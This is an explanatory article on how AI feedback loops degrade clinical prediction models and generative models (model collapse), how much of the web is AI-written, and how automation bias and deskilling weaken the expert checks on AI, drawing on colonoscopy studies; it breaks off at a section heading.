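A hospital that never retrains a model may still have a problem if it builds or buys another one. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated three situations using about 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. The HealthDay report on two models used together is based on this study.

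In the first situation, a hospital uses a model that predicts death in intensive care and retrains it on the resulting records. When a warning saves a patient, the record links a dangerous set of test results to survival. The researchers varied, from 5% to 75%, the share of correct alarms that saved a patient. After each retraining they reset the threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so any harm to the model appeared as more false alarms (lower specificity).

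In the second situation, a hospital first uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. By preventing some of these injuries, staff also prevent some deaths. Developers then train a new model to predict death from that period's records. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. The records contained 18 fewer deaths when 5% of the kidney model's correct alarms worked, and 185 fewer when half of them did. The death model is therefore trained on altered outcomes before anyone has used it, and its developers may not know that the kidney model exists.

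In the third situation, the hospital runs both models at once. If staff act on a kidney warning, the patient's condition changes, so a prediction of death based on the earlier blood tests is out of date. The study measured "effective accuracy", the share of all predictions that were still valid and correct.

These figures come from the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). For the first two situations, "low" means that 5% of correct alarms prevented the outcome, and "high" means that 50% did. For two models at once, "low" means that staff acted on 10% of correct alarms, and "high" means that they acted on 75%, whether or not this helped.

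| Situation | Measure | No influence on care | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death model retrained on its own records | Average specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| New death model after a kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Both at once: kidney model | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Both at once: death model | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

In the published article, specificity fell by 9% to 39% in relative terms after one retraining, and by 8% to 15% for the new death model. The preprint's worst retraining result was at the lowest setting, where specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one update. Out of 100 patients who would survive, the model would raise a false alarm for 73 instead of 56.

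Saving 5% of correctly flagged patients did a surprising amount of damage in the simulation. Part of the damage may come from another assumption, that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared would die through neglect. If 10% of patients die, as in Adam and colleagues' sample, neglect adds about as many deaths to the records as the alarms remove. Those extra deaths are among patients who looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more people.

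The figures for two models at once also depend on counting an out-of-date prediction as a failure, even if it turned out to be right. At the highest setting, about 25% of the kidney predictions became invalid, and effective accuracy fell by the same 25%. The result therefore shows how often predictions go out of date, but gives little information about how often the outdated ones are wrong.

Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs, which didn't fully restore performance. The first gave the model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on a prediction for that patient, but the retrained model relied too heavily on this input and did worse on new patients. The second removed patients from the training data if staff had acted on a prediction for them, which leaves fewer examples of an already rare outcome. Both repairs require a record of which predictions staff acted on. In the University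 of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the affected patients.

### How large is the effect in a real hospital?

All the results so far come from simulations. They use real patients' records, but the researchers decided how doctors would respond and which outcomes would change. Better evidence comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which in October 2020 introduced CHARTwatch, a model that predicts patient deterioration on medical wards.

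In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts from a deployed clinical model to help decide whether to retrain it. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts. Clinicians classed 36 alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and those who agreed were more likely to act. The researchers then simulated retraining at several rates of successful intervention and judged that a rate of 10% best matched what they had seen. They estimate that a single retraining would change the AUROC by less than 2%, although the changes add up over time.

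This is much milder than the result from Vaid and colleagues, in which AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining at a rate of only 5%. The difference suggests that the damage depends heavily on how developers retrain and on what else the simulation assumes about staff. But the Toronto study is a conference poster about one model, based on 100 alerts, and the retraining was still simulated.

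Colacci and colleagues also tested a repair, removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them. They found that this may help. But it also removes false alarms. In the ward example, it would delete the 800 flagged patients who stayed well and leave the 200 who deteriorated, so a model trained on that year alone would put the risk at 100%. Staff would keep treating these patients, which is an improvement on the loop, but the stated risk would be meaningless.

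Some field evidence comes from outside medicine. Adam and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis of the model that the property website Zillow uses to estimate house prices. The analysis found that the model amplified pricing errors, particularly by pushing prices up when its estimates were too high.

### When the loop stays within limits

Feedback doesn't always make a model worse indefinitely. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a setting in which people label some new cases, the current model labels the rest, and developers retrain on everything. For example, some users tag their photos by hand while others accept a model's suggestions.

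Suppose some photos of women at work in a hospital don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds of the women are nurses. A model that always gives the likelier answer tags all of them as nurses, which makes the next training set more biased. A model that tags a random two-thirds as nurses and the rest as doctors keeps the proportion the same.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on the bias. Let m be the number of new cases that people label in each round, k the number that the model labels, and δ the most by which a model exaggerates a proportion in its training data. If δ doesn't grow as the data accumulate, then

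total exaggeration ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

Suppose people label 20% of new cases and the model labels the rest, always overstating the proportion of positive cases in its training data by 2 percentage points. The model's labels raise the proportion in the data, and the human labels lower it. These effects balance when the data are 8 points too high, because the human labels are then 8 points below the average and the model's labels, which are four times as numerous, are 2 points above it. The model is then 10 points too high, five times its original error. If people stop labelling new cases, this limit on the error disappears.

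The experiments simulated the loop on standard image collections. In one collection, half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 points, and its overall accuracy had improved because it had more data. The other experiment used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people shown were women. Before retraining, the model answered "female" 90% of the time, 20 points too often. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, and it still reached 95% when people labelled half of the new pictures. With an initial error that large, the formula allows the bias to reach 100%, so it sets no useful limit.

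A hospital couldn't simply adopt the model that preserves proportions, because a patient needs the more likely diagnosis. For the ambiguous photos, random tagging is right 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering "nurse". The theory also assumes that the model never influences the human labels. If a radiologist makes a diagnosis after seeing the system's output, that label may belong partly in k, even though the record lists it as human.

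## What happens when systems learn from one another's outputs?

Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias holds only while people keep labelling some of the new cases. If they stop, a model learns entirely from synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model. Suppose a hospital is not allowed to share its patients' radiology reports, so it trains a model on them and publishes 1,000 reports generated by the model. Another group trains its own model on those and publishes 1,000 more. Even if every report is plausible, rare findings can disappear, which is the first stage of model collapse.

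### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a finding appears in one of every 1,000 real reports, and a first model generates 1,000 reports, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them mentions the finding is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those reports can't restore the finding, because it is missing from the training data.

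If the finding survives the first round, it can still be lost in the next. When every model copies the frequencies in its 1,000 reports exactly, the chance that the finding has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. If it survives ten rounds, it is on average about six times as common as it should be. A finding that appears in one report in ten would almost certainly survive all ten rounds.

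The second calculation concerns a measurement, such as a blood test, whose results follow a bell curve. A model fits a curve to 100 results by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the curve that makes those results most probable. It then generates 100 new results, and the next model fits a curve to those. Each fit underestimates the variance, a measure of how spread out the results are, by 1% on average, because the method measures distances from the sample's average instead of the true average. After 100 rounds, the curve keeps on average 0.99^100, or 37%, of its original variance. A few runs that keep much more raise this average, and in half of all runs less than about 13% remains.

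Larger samples would nearly solve this problem. With 10,000 results in each round, the curve would keep 99% of its variance after 100 rounds. But Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, point to a cause that larger samples don't remove. The usual methods for generating text favour likely words, so the output is less varied than what the model learned. If generation removes 10% of the variance in each round, about 35% remains after ten rounds.

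The standard reference on collapse is a 2024 *Nature* article by Shumailov and colleagues. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) summarises this early work, in which a single model learns from its own output and loses rare cases before its quality declines.

### What keeps the loop from collapsing

Both calculations assume that each round's data replace the data from the round before. According to Liu and Han, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that accumulating the data instead avoids collapse. In the bell-curve example, if the developers keep every result, the 100 new ones make up half of the pool in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. The expected loss of variance in round t is therefore 1/t² of one per cent, and the losses add up to less than 1.7% however many rounds there are.

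The pool of accumulated data grows with every round, so training takes more compute. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) instead trained each generation on a fixed-size sample of the pool. Liu and Han describe this approach as producing gradual degradation.

Another remedy is to keep adding real data. Bertrand and colleagues (2024) found that retraining stays stable if enough of the training data is real. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that, in an idealised loop with no fresh data, the distribution shrinks until the model produces the same output every time. Any steady supply of real data, however small, prevents this. The samples then match the original distribution when averaged over many possible runs of the loop, but those from any one run are noisier than real data would be.

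The bell curve shows how much the noise increases. Each of the 100 results has a 1% chance of being real in the second row of this table and a 10% chance in the third. The last column gives the typical error in the curve's centre, in units of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

| Data used in each round | Variance kept after 100 rounds | Variance kept in the long run | Error in the centre after 100 rounds |
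|---|---|---|---|
| 100 results from the latest model | 37% | 0% | 0.80 |
| The same, but 1% real | 68% | 66% | 0.57 |
| The same, but 10% real | 95% | 95% | 0.22 |
| All results so far, pooled | 98% | 98% | 0.13 |
| 100 new real results | 99% | 99% | 0.10 |

Whether the second row counts as collapse depends on the definition. The variance never reaches zero, so in Borkar's sense the model hasn't collapsed. But its centre is almost six times as far off as it would be with real data, and no laboratory would accept that. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use the term "model collapse" for several distinct things, which may explain why some published claims seem to contradict each other. Shabgahi and colleagues cite a 2024 result that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models or datasets don't reliably prevent it. That is compatible with the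 work on accumulation if one group uses "collapse" to mean "worse than training on real data" and the other uses it to mean "getting worse without limit".

Selecting which outputs to train on can also help, and Liu and Han list work by Feng and colleagues (2025) on verifying synthetic data before training. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones but only 20% of the wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted outputs are then right, so the next model trains on better data than the last one produced. The improvement comes from the checker's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. If the checker learned from the same records as the model and accepts 90% of the wrong outputs too, the accepted data are still only 80% right. Selection also can't restore a finding that none of the outputs mention.

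Shabgahi and colleagues tried to prevent collapse without a separate checker. They noticed that a model is unusually confident about text it wrote, so during training their method ignores any word that the model predicts with a probability above some threshold. They added fresh human text at each of six stages while synthetic text accumulated, and report that models could tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because in their bell-curve demonstration a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse, but at 0.80 the variance could grow out of control.

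### Networks of models

On the web, a new model learns from text by many other models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent this as a graph, with an arrow from model j to model i if i trains on j's output. The weight w_ij is the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j, so the weights into each model add up to 1. In round t, developers retrain model i by choosing the parameters

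θ_i(t) = argmax_θ { E_{x∼real_i} log p_θ(x) + λ_i Σ_j w_ij E_{x∼p_j(t−1)} log p_θ(x) }

The first term increases with the probability the model assigns to its own real data, and the second with the probability it assigns to what its sources generated in the previous round. The weight λ_i sets the balance between them. Half of the training data are synthetic when λ_i = 1, and 80% are when λ_i = 4.

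Wei and colleagues ask whether a small disturbance to one model, such as from a batch of bad data, will fade if the models have already reached a fixed point, where another round of retraining changes nothing. They give each model an amplification factor, β_i, for how strongly retraining can pass on a disturbance that arrives through synthetic data. This factor rises with the share of synthetic data and falls when the real data constrain the model more tightly. Multiplying the factors by the weights gives a matrix D with entries β_i × w_ij. The spectral radius of D is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round under repeated multiplication by D. If it is below 1, small disturbances fade and the models return to the fixed point.

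A related quantity, the cycle gain, is the geometric mean of the entries of D along a closed loop of models, which gives the average growth of a disturbance per step. Suppose two models train only on each other's outputs and on real data. If one doubles any disturbance and the other cuts it to 30%, a full circuit multiplies it by 0.6. The cycle gain is √0.6, or about 0.77, so the disturbance fades even though one model amplifies it. If the second model cut the disturbance only to 60%, each circuit would multiply it by 1.2, so it would grow and the condition would fail.

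The spectral radius is never smaller than the largest cycle gain, so one strong loop is enough to violate the condition. But checking loops one at a time can miss a problem. If three models each draw equally on all three, and each has a β of 1.2, every loop has a cycle gain of only 0.4 while the spectral radius is 1.2. If all the models have the same β, the spectral radius always equals β. The shape of the network matters only when the models' β values differ, because it then determines whether the models with high β learn from one another.

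A network that fails the theorem's condition may still be stable. The result covers only small disturbances near a fixed point, which Wei and colleagues assume exists. They tested the idea by repeatedly retraining four image generators on mixtures of real and generated pictures. Image quality fell as the share of generated pictures rose in every network they tried. Shorter loops reduced the damage in this experiment but sometimes made it worse in a simpler one with artificial data, so loop length alone is a poor predictor of the damage.

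They also show that shared training makes models more alike. In the simplest case, where every model trains equally on the outputs of all the models and reproduces its training mixture exactly, differences between models shrink by a factor of 1 + λ. Suppose several hospitals train generators of patient records this way, with half of the data synthetic, and one hospital's patients are on average ten years older than the group's. Its generator would produce patients who are on average only five years older, so the generated patients would differ less between hospitals than the real ones do.

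### Eight models that drifted together

Liu and Han studied what happens if one company's model writes most of the text that all later models learn from. They used a network of real but small language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters each. The question is practical because an industry survey they cite estimates that three providers receive 88% of what American companies spend on access to language models.

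In each generation, eight models continued short passages of human text. The researchers mixed the results into a pool of 2,100 texts and trained the original version of each model on it. After five generations with equal shares, common function words such as "the" and "of" had fallen from 211 to 78 per thousand words. The models dropped articles and pronouns but didn't start repeating themselves. Late in a text, they often produced chains of loosely related long words.

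The models drifted closely together, which is worrying for monitoring. On the researchers' main measure of distance between texts, the models ended an average of 83 units from where they had started, but were never more than about 11 units from one another. An engineer who compared the eight models with each other would have seen little change. On a second measure, the models got closer together as they drifted, which would have misled the engineer further. The engineer would have had to compare the models with the original text to find the problem.

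The researchers then gave one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, a larger share of the pool. This didn't bring the other models any closer to Phi-2 than equal shares had. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, it mainly delayed the group's drift. After five generations, the group was 2.7 generations behind in one run and 2.5 in the other. Phi-2 hardly drifted when it learned mostly from itself, so it kept filling the pool with text like that from an early stage of the drift. When Phi-2 wrote half of the pool, it slowed the group by about one generation, but Qwen3-1.7B didn't slow the group at all with the same share.

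The models also drifted 42% less when human text replaced half of a pool that Phi-2 had dominated. Real data helps more with the bell curve, where even 10% prevents most of the loss. A likely reason is that the bell curve loses variance by chance, whereas something in this experiment pushed the text in the same direction every round.

Liu and Han traced the fall in function words to the penalties they had given each model for reusing words. They had added the penalties to avoid repetitive text, but function words are the words that sentences reuse most. When they removed the penalties, the rate of function words started at 302 per thousand and rose. The models also began to repeat themselves, and by the fourth generation a filter was rejecting about half of the texts from the equal-shares group. The fall from 211 to 78 therefore shows that a minor choice about how to generate text can set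 the direction in which a whole group of models drifts. It isn't evidence of a general law about what models lose.

Other experiments are less reassuring about concentration. Vu and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on each other's outputs converge. Their experiment continued training each model from its previous state for fifteen generations, so one model's influence on another could build up, whereas Liu and Han restarted from the original versions every time. Hodel and West (2025) split a fixed body of text among several models, trained each on its own part, and found that using fewer models with larger parts sped up collapse. Concentration in their experiment removed models and the variety they provided, while Liu and Han kept all eight models and changed only their shares.

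### How much of the web do machines write?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much of the web contains AI text. It sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for training, and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the two years before. It was higher on .com pages (30%) than on .edu and .gov pages (6% each), and lowest on the sites that other sites link to most.

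*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, used the same archive and main detector but got a much lower figure for English pages. Liu and Han cite an industry count far higher than either figure.

| Pages counted | Share with AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All languages, August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
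| English only, August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English, July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English, dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| English, first found in April 2025, any AI text at all | 74% | Industry count in Liu and Han |

The estimates differ largely because the researchers counted different things. New pages contain more AI text than old ones, and a count of pages with "any AI text at all" includes those with very little. The 35% figure also covers only pages with a publication date, which Pew Research Center says make up 10% to 15% of its samples.

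The gap between 10% and 33% is harder to explain, since both figures describe English pages of all ages in the same summer. One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably almost all by mistake. On a public test set, at the setting that Visokay and colleagues used, the same detector caught 72% of machine-written English texts. Correcting for those two rates raises Pew's figure from 10% to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text, which make up about 42% of the archive. If Pew's sample included such pages and the detector flagged none of them, the corrected share among the remaining pages would be about 22%. A gap between the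 two teams' estimates would remain, and the teams set different thresholds for calling a page AI-written.

Both figures are less certain than they look. Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9% to 24.4%, but this depends on assumptions about their detector's sensitivity, the share of machine-written text it catches, which nobody can check on the web itself. They can measure false positives on pages from before 2022, because those almost certainly had human authors. They can't be sure what wrote newer pages, so they had to estimate sensitivity from test collections, in which much of the machine-written text came from models of about 2023. Outside English, their detector caught only 36% of machine-written texts. If it catches half of them on the web, their estimate for non-English pages would drop from 17% to about 12%.

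The detector's false positive rate also varied, at 4.5% for old English pages and 28.5% for old bilingual ones. It tended to flag many pages from the same site, probably because it was reacting to page templates. A developer who used it to clean a training set would therefore discard a lot of human writing and still keep much of the machine-written text.

### Does collapse threaten models in use?

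There is good evidence against the dramatic version of the worry. The most capable models kept improving through 2026 even as the web filled with machine-written text. Developers also deliberately train models on synthetic data. Wei and colleagues mention several older examples: Orca learned from answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, Phi-3 relied heavily on text from larger models, and the image generator DALL·E 3 learned from captions rewritten by another model.

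These examples differ from the loop in the calculations. Orca learned from stronger models, so the synthetic data contained information it lacked. Developers can also choose which outputs to use and keep their old human text, which many collapse experiments discard after each round. According to Shabgahi and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues criticise earlier studies for unrealistic settings of this sort. The share of AI text on the web is also modest by the standards of the calculations. If 24% of the bell curve's data were synthetic in each round, the curve would keep 98.9% of its variance, compared with 99% with real data alone.

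But a model's average performance could improve even as it lost rare cases, such as the hospital's one-in-1,000 finding. To detect the loss, someone would have to test the model on enough real examples of that finding, which are scarce. Specialised fields are more exposed to this loss than general web text because they have fewer records, so the results of running such a loop on clinical records are especially relevant.

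Old human text also gives less protection as the world changes. An archive from before 2022 stays free of ChatGPT's influence, but it contains nothing about a disease first described in 2025. Developers need recent text to keep up with drift, and AI wrote or edited much more of it than of older text. A hospital that retrains on its latest records has the same problem if nobody noted which ones a model wrote.

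## What is lost when experts stop checking?

Human labels limit the bias in a feedback loop, and fresh real data can prevent model collapse. Both remedies need experts who still examine cases for themselves. When a hospital lets a system clear scans without a radiologist, it loses independent labels straight away. The remaining radiologists may lose skill with less practice. Eventually fewer students may train as radiologists, leaving too few to replace those who retire.

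Lost labels are easier to replace than lost skill. A hospital can get labels again within weeks by paying experts to re-read old scans, as long as it can find experts who still read them well. An out-of-practice radiologist needs time to regain that skill, and a new one needs years of training.

### How a better machine could remove its own checkers

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), law professors Froomkin and Kerr and computer scientist Pineau explain how all of this could follow from a system that really is better than doctors. Their argument starts with American malpractice law.

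Doctors have a legal duty to show the ordinary skill of a reasonably competent doctor in the same position, and what such a doctor would do changes with technology. Courts expected doctors to X-ray suspected fractures very soon after X-rays became available. Automated defibrillators became standard for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. If a system becomes demonstrably better than radiologists at reading scans, a hospital that relies on radiologists alone will be easier to sue when one of them misses a tumour. Cost would be a weak excuse, because the software can run anywhere and the hospital need only send it the images.

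The law can also keep supporting a technology after the evidence for it has weakened. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies during labour would halve cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but Froomkin and colleagues note that the malpractice verdicts continued.

At first, a hospital pays for the system and for the same number of radiologists as before to check it. It saves money only by employing fewer radiologists, which leaves each one with more cases to review. Students then avoid the specialty because it has few jobs, and hospitals spend their training budgets elsewhere.

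When experts stop checking, the system's own diagnoses fill the database. If the system also chooses treatments, the treatments on record become less varied. A system that always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer produces no evidence about whether radiotherapy would work better.

Once experts stop checking, poor results are hard for either the system or an outside observer to detect. A surgeon who operates and finds no tumour quickly discovers a false alarm, but a missed tumour may take years to cause symptoms, and the patient may die of something else first. If the same symptoms always lead to the same wrong diagnosis, nothing in the records indicates the right one.

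Froomkin and colleagues use the term "diagnostic monoculture" for a situation in which medicine and the law have standardised on mechanised diagnosis in some sub-specialty. They worry that the diagnostic system might stop improving and that nobody could be confident it was still as good as when it replaced the doctors, though they don't claim that it must get worse.

A new scanner would make the shortage of experts obvious. A radiologist who can recognise a tumour on an old image can probably recognise it on a sharper one, but a system needs new labelled images. Sometimes the old system can supply the labels. For skin cancer, a clinic could photograph the same patch of skin with the old and new cameras and attach the old system's diagnosis to the new picture. For CT, scanning people twice would expose many patients to extra radiation. In either case, the new system would also learn the old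 one's mistakes.

### Remedies, and how the argument looks in 2026

Froomkin and colleagues consider ten remedies. Six are technical or economic: a control group, "red" and "blue" teams, alternative AI systems, more transparency, a tax on machine learning to change incentives, and a tax to pay for a corps of expert radiologists. The other four would change the law. Courts could go back to judging doctors by the standards of their own locality, or lawmakers could create a broad or a narrow exception to malpractice law for machine learning. They favour the fourth legal change, which would define the standard of care as a human doctor plus the machine, with the doctor taking a meaningful part in the diagnosis. They concede that this is expensive, because it gives up the savings from employing fewer doctors.

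The argument assumes that a machine is demonstrably better than doctors. In 2026 this is still disputed even for colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI extensively. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, point out that randomised trials found a benefit but more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned it. The AI in these studies also assisted doctors rather than replacing them. While the evidence is this mixed, a court has little reason to treat a doctor who works without AI as negligent.

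The removal of specialists has gone further in a few narrow tasks. In 2018, American regulators approved a system that detects diabetic eye disease without input from a trained doctor, and autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays would remove radiologists from another task. Evidence on whether AI deters trainees was already contradictory when Froomkin and colleagues wrote. In a survey at 17 Canadian medical schools, fear of being displaced by AI discouraged many students from choosing radiology. But in the United States, the share of applicants choosing diagnostic radiology in 2017–2018 was the highest since 2010.

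The claim that errors would be hard to notice has gained support since 2019. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, statistical methods that could find random label errors were much worse at finding errors that a model had introduced. This part of the argument applies to any system whose outputs people stop checking, even if the system is no better than doctors.

### Why a required check gets weaker

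A rule that a doctor must review every diagnosis keeps a person in the process but doesn't guarantee that the review finds mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers install automatic control because it does a job better than the human operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working and take over when it fails. The operator gets little practice but has to step in when something unusual has happened and the job is hardest.

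Checking gets weaker partly because errors are rare. In the screening example, only about one cleared scan in 1,000 is a missed case, so a radiologist who re-read one scan a minute would work for nearly 16 hours, on average, before reaching one. During that time, careful and careless reading produce almost the same results, so she gets very little feedback on how well she is checking.

Time pressure makes this worse. The hospital saves money by giving each doctor more cases, and Froomkin and colleagues doubt that a doctor with so many cases would often catch subtle errors, though an absurd answer would still stand out. The doctor's legal liability would probably stay the same, so she could take the blame for errors she had no time to find.

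Checkers also have good reason to defer to a system that is usually right. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis in 99% of cases, a radiologist working alone does so in 95%, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 cases they disagree 590 times. The system is right in 495 of those cases and the radiologist in 95. If she always defers to the system, she will be right more often than if she always keeps her own diagnosis. But she will let through all 100 of the system's errors, including the 95 she would have caught. Malpractice law gives her another reason to defer, since a doctor who overrules a better system and turns out to be wrong is in a weak position in court.

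To monitor the system, the hospital only needs the radiologist to record her opinion before she sees the system's answer, as Adam and colleagues suggest. Her opinion doesn't have to prevail when the two disagree. The 590 disagreements would contain 95 of the system's 100 errors, so a second expert could find most of the errors by reviewing 6% of the cases. If the radiologist sees the system's answer first and agrees with it, the record won't include her independent opinion.

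Automation bias is the usual name for deferring to a system even when it is wrong. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an immediate failure of judgement at the bedside. The paper contrasts it with "skill reallocation", a slower change in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and pay more attention to other tasks.

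Experiments suggest that an AI tool can change how people examine images as well as what they decide. In one experiment on mammograms, doctors detected less when they expected computer support. In another, doctors watching colonoscopies moved their eyes over a shorter distance when AI was marking possible growths. Levartovsky and Kopylov add that the colonoscopy doctors mistook normal tissue for growths more often, and infer that they were waiting for the markings instead of searching systematically. Both experiments were short, so they don't show whether the habit persists when the AI is off.

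### The colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how this rate changed after four Polish centres introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and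 had 28 years of experience on average.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The margin of error for this six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The table's after-AI rates for individual centres are derived from the study's totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
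|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

Most of the drop came from the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

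The patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. People from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors may also have hurried because of the extra work, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

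The results from the days with AI make it harder to blame deskilling alone. The detection rate on those days was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, so that 22.4% was a normal rate for them without AI, a rise of a fifth would give about 27%, not far from the observed 25.3%. But the figures would look much the same if the doctors had begun to search less carefully on all days, with or without AI.

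Even if AI caused the whole drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to work without AI. That would be a change of habit, which is probably easier to reverse than a loss of ability. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that it was designed to generate hypotheses and that the next step is rigorous trials.

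### What later studies found

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The closest thing to a replication is the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, including Mori, who also co-authored the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

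| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI. The apparent lasting gain in their later rate, 36.3%, disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly.

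This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it may seem. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Also, the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. But experts at a hospital that monitors a system in daily use are in the Polish doctors' position, because they still work with the system most of the time.

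There is some evidence that doctors can learn from AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Doctors who already had a detection rate of at least 25% improved over time even in the rooms without AI, and the others didn't get worse. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the study had no group that never used AI, so it can't show how much the AI contributed.

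Budzyń and colleagues also warned that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials in which the same doctors did both may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. An American study described in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) avoids this problem by using separate facilities. It covered over 334,000 colonoscopies, with AI at 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities and 97 other facilities as controls. Adenoma detection was higher with AI at every skill level. So the benefit can't come only from comparing AI with doctors whose skills had declined from using it, though the study doesn't show how the doctors with AI would perform without it.

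van de Sande and colleagues compare skill reallocation to what happened with calculators and autopilots, and argue that it isn't harmful in itself. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. For patient care, the comparison with calculators is reasonable as long as the tool works and is available. But an expert who produces an independent label has to work without the tool, so the skill that doctors can most easily do without in daily practice is the one that monitoring needs.

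A loss of skill can also hide a system's decline. In the screening example, suppose that an expert re-reads every cleared scan and catches 90% of the missed cases. When the system misses 100 cases a year, she finds 90. Suppose the system then gets worse and misses 200, while her sensitivity drops by a fifth, to 72%, which is roughly the relative fall in the Polish study. She now finds 144. The number of missed cases has doubled, but her count has risen by only 60%. If her sensitivity had halved, she would still have found 90.

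### Expert labels are imperfect to begin with

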